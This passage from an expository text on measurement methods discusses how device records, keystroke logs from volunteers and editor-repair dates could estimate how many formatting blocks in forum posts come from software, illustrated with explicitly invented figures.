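Device records could supply that field. Email headers often name the mail program, and a forum may log whether a post came from its app. These records would also cover writers who never apologise, and would allow comparison of the same person's posts from two devices. If someone's posts are blocks 60% of the time from a phone and 5% of the time from a computer, the phone or its editor probably contributes, though the person may instead write more hastily on a phone or break lines differently there on purpose.

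Keystroke logs come closer to settling the question because they record whether the writer pressed return, and whether the writer typed "there" or the keyboard software inserted it. But they also contain everything people typed and deleted, so a team could reasonably collect them only from a small number of volunteers.

Suppose the volunteers produce 300 blocks, and the logs show that the site made 120 of them, 12 of which carry a remark. The coverage is 10%, but with so few remarks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 17%. Dividing 4.3% by those limits puts the tool's share of the 10,000 posts between about 25% and 80%. The logs alone give a much more precise estimate of 40% (120 out of 300), give or take about 6 points. If the volunteers are typical, the team can estimate the overall share without the remarks. It still needs them for old posts that nobody logged and to identify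 likely artefacts in the collection.

Software changes provide another check. If a forum repairs its editor on a known date, tool-made blocks should stop almost at once, while people who like blocks will keep writing them. Suppose members post 10,000 blocks in the month before the repair and 6,000 in the month after, and the total number of posts stays about the same. The editor probably caused 4,000 of the first month's blocks. The stray symbols that replaced "i" on iPhones in 2017 would decline more gradually after Apple released its correction, because people update their phones at different times.

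The comparison can mislead if something else changed that month, such as the start of a school term, so the team should also look at a similar forum that kept its old editor. A pattern that continues after the repair may still have begun with the software, if newcomers had learned to copy it.

The repair also tests whether people apologise because of the formatting fault or out of habit. At the invented rates, apologies should fall from 430 in the month before the repair to about 30 in the month after. If 300 people a month still apologised for formatting that the site no longer spoiled, the team would know that most of its labels had come from habit.
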